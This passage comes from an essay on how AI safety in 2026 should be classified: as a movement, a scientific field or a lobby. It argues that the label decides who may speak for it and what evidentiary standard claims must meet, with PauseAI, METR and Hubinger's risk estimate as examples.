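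A sequence of stages fails as an account of AI safety as a whole in 2026, because it hides that different organisations were doing different things at the same time. That autumn, the Alignment Journal was seeking papers, Public First was spending money on candidates and PauseAI was marching through London.

The answer becomes an evasion when people use it to choose whichever label comes with the lowest standards. Suppose a researcher defends an unchecked result by saying that the danger is too close to wait for peer review. A campaigner can reasonably say this. But if the same researcher then tells a minister that the science is clear, he is claiming the authority of a process he skipped. There is nothing wrong with being both a scientist and a campaigner, as Linus Pauling was when he opposed nuclear testing, but listeners need to know in which role he is making a claim.

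### What depends on the label

Whether AI safety is called a movement, a scientific field or an elite lobby affects who may speak for it. In a scientific field, people earn the right to be heard on subjects where their work has survived criticism. In a movement, they speak for others who have chosen to join them. A lobbyist speaks for whoever is paying, and ought to say who that is. An official who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network should therefore ask the people who test models. But their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the public ought to bear. On that question, a PauseAI volunteer, a METR researcher and someone with no connection to either group have an equal right to an opinion.

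How AI safety is classified also affects what standard a claim has to meet. Evan Hubinger offered his figure of more than 10% only as his personal view. A scientific estimate would need a method that others could repeat, while testimony from someone who works on the problem needs to be sincere and well informed, and his may be both. PauseAI can fairly put the number on a placard with Hubinger's name next to it, but a government report would be wrong to print it as a finding. A company's claim that its new model is safe to release should face a much stricter test than either, because other people bear the consequences if it is wrong. The demands of Vishwarupe and colleagues seem about right for claims of this kind.

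The choice of theory matters for similar reasons. Frickel and Gross's theory suits the research groups, and research on moral shocks and recruitment better suits the marchers. Neither was designed for company safety teams, whose size depends largely on what their employers decide to spend. Counting only the people who work full time on AI safety makes the movement look tiny, and counting PauseAI's sign-ups makes the field look enormous. The two sides of the ideas-versus-money dispute often disagree because they are describing different groups. Those who credit money usually have research and policy organisations in mind, while those who credit ideas can point to PauseAI.
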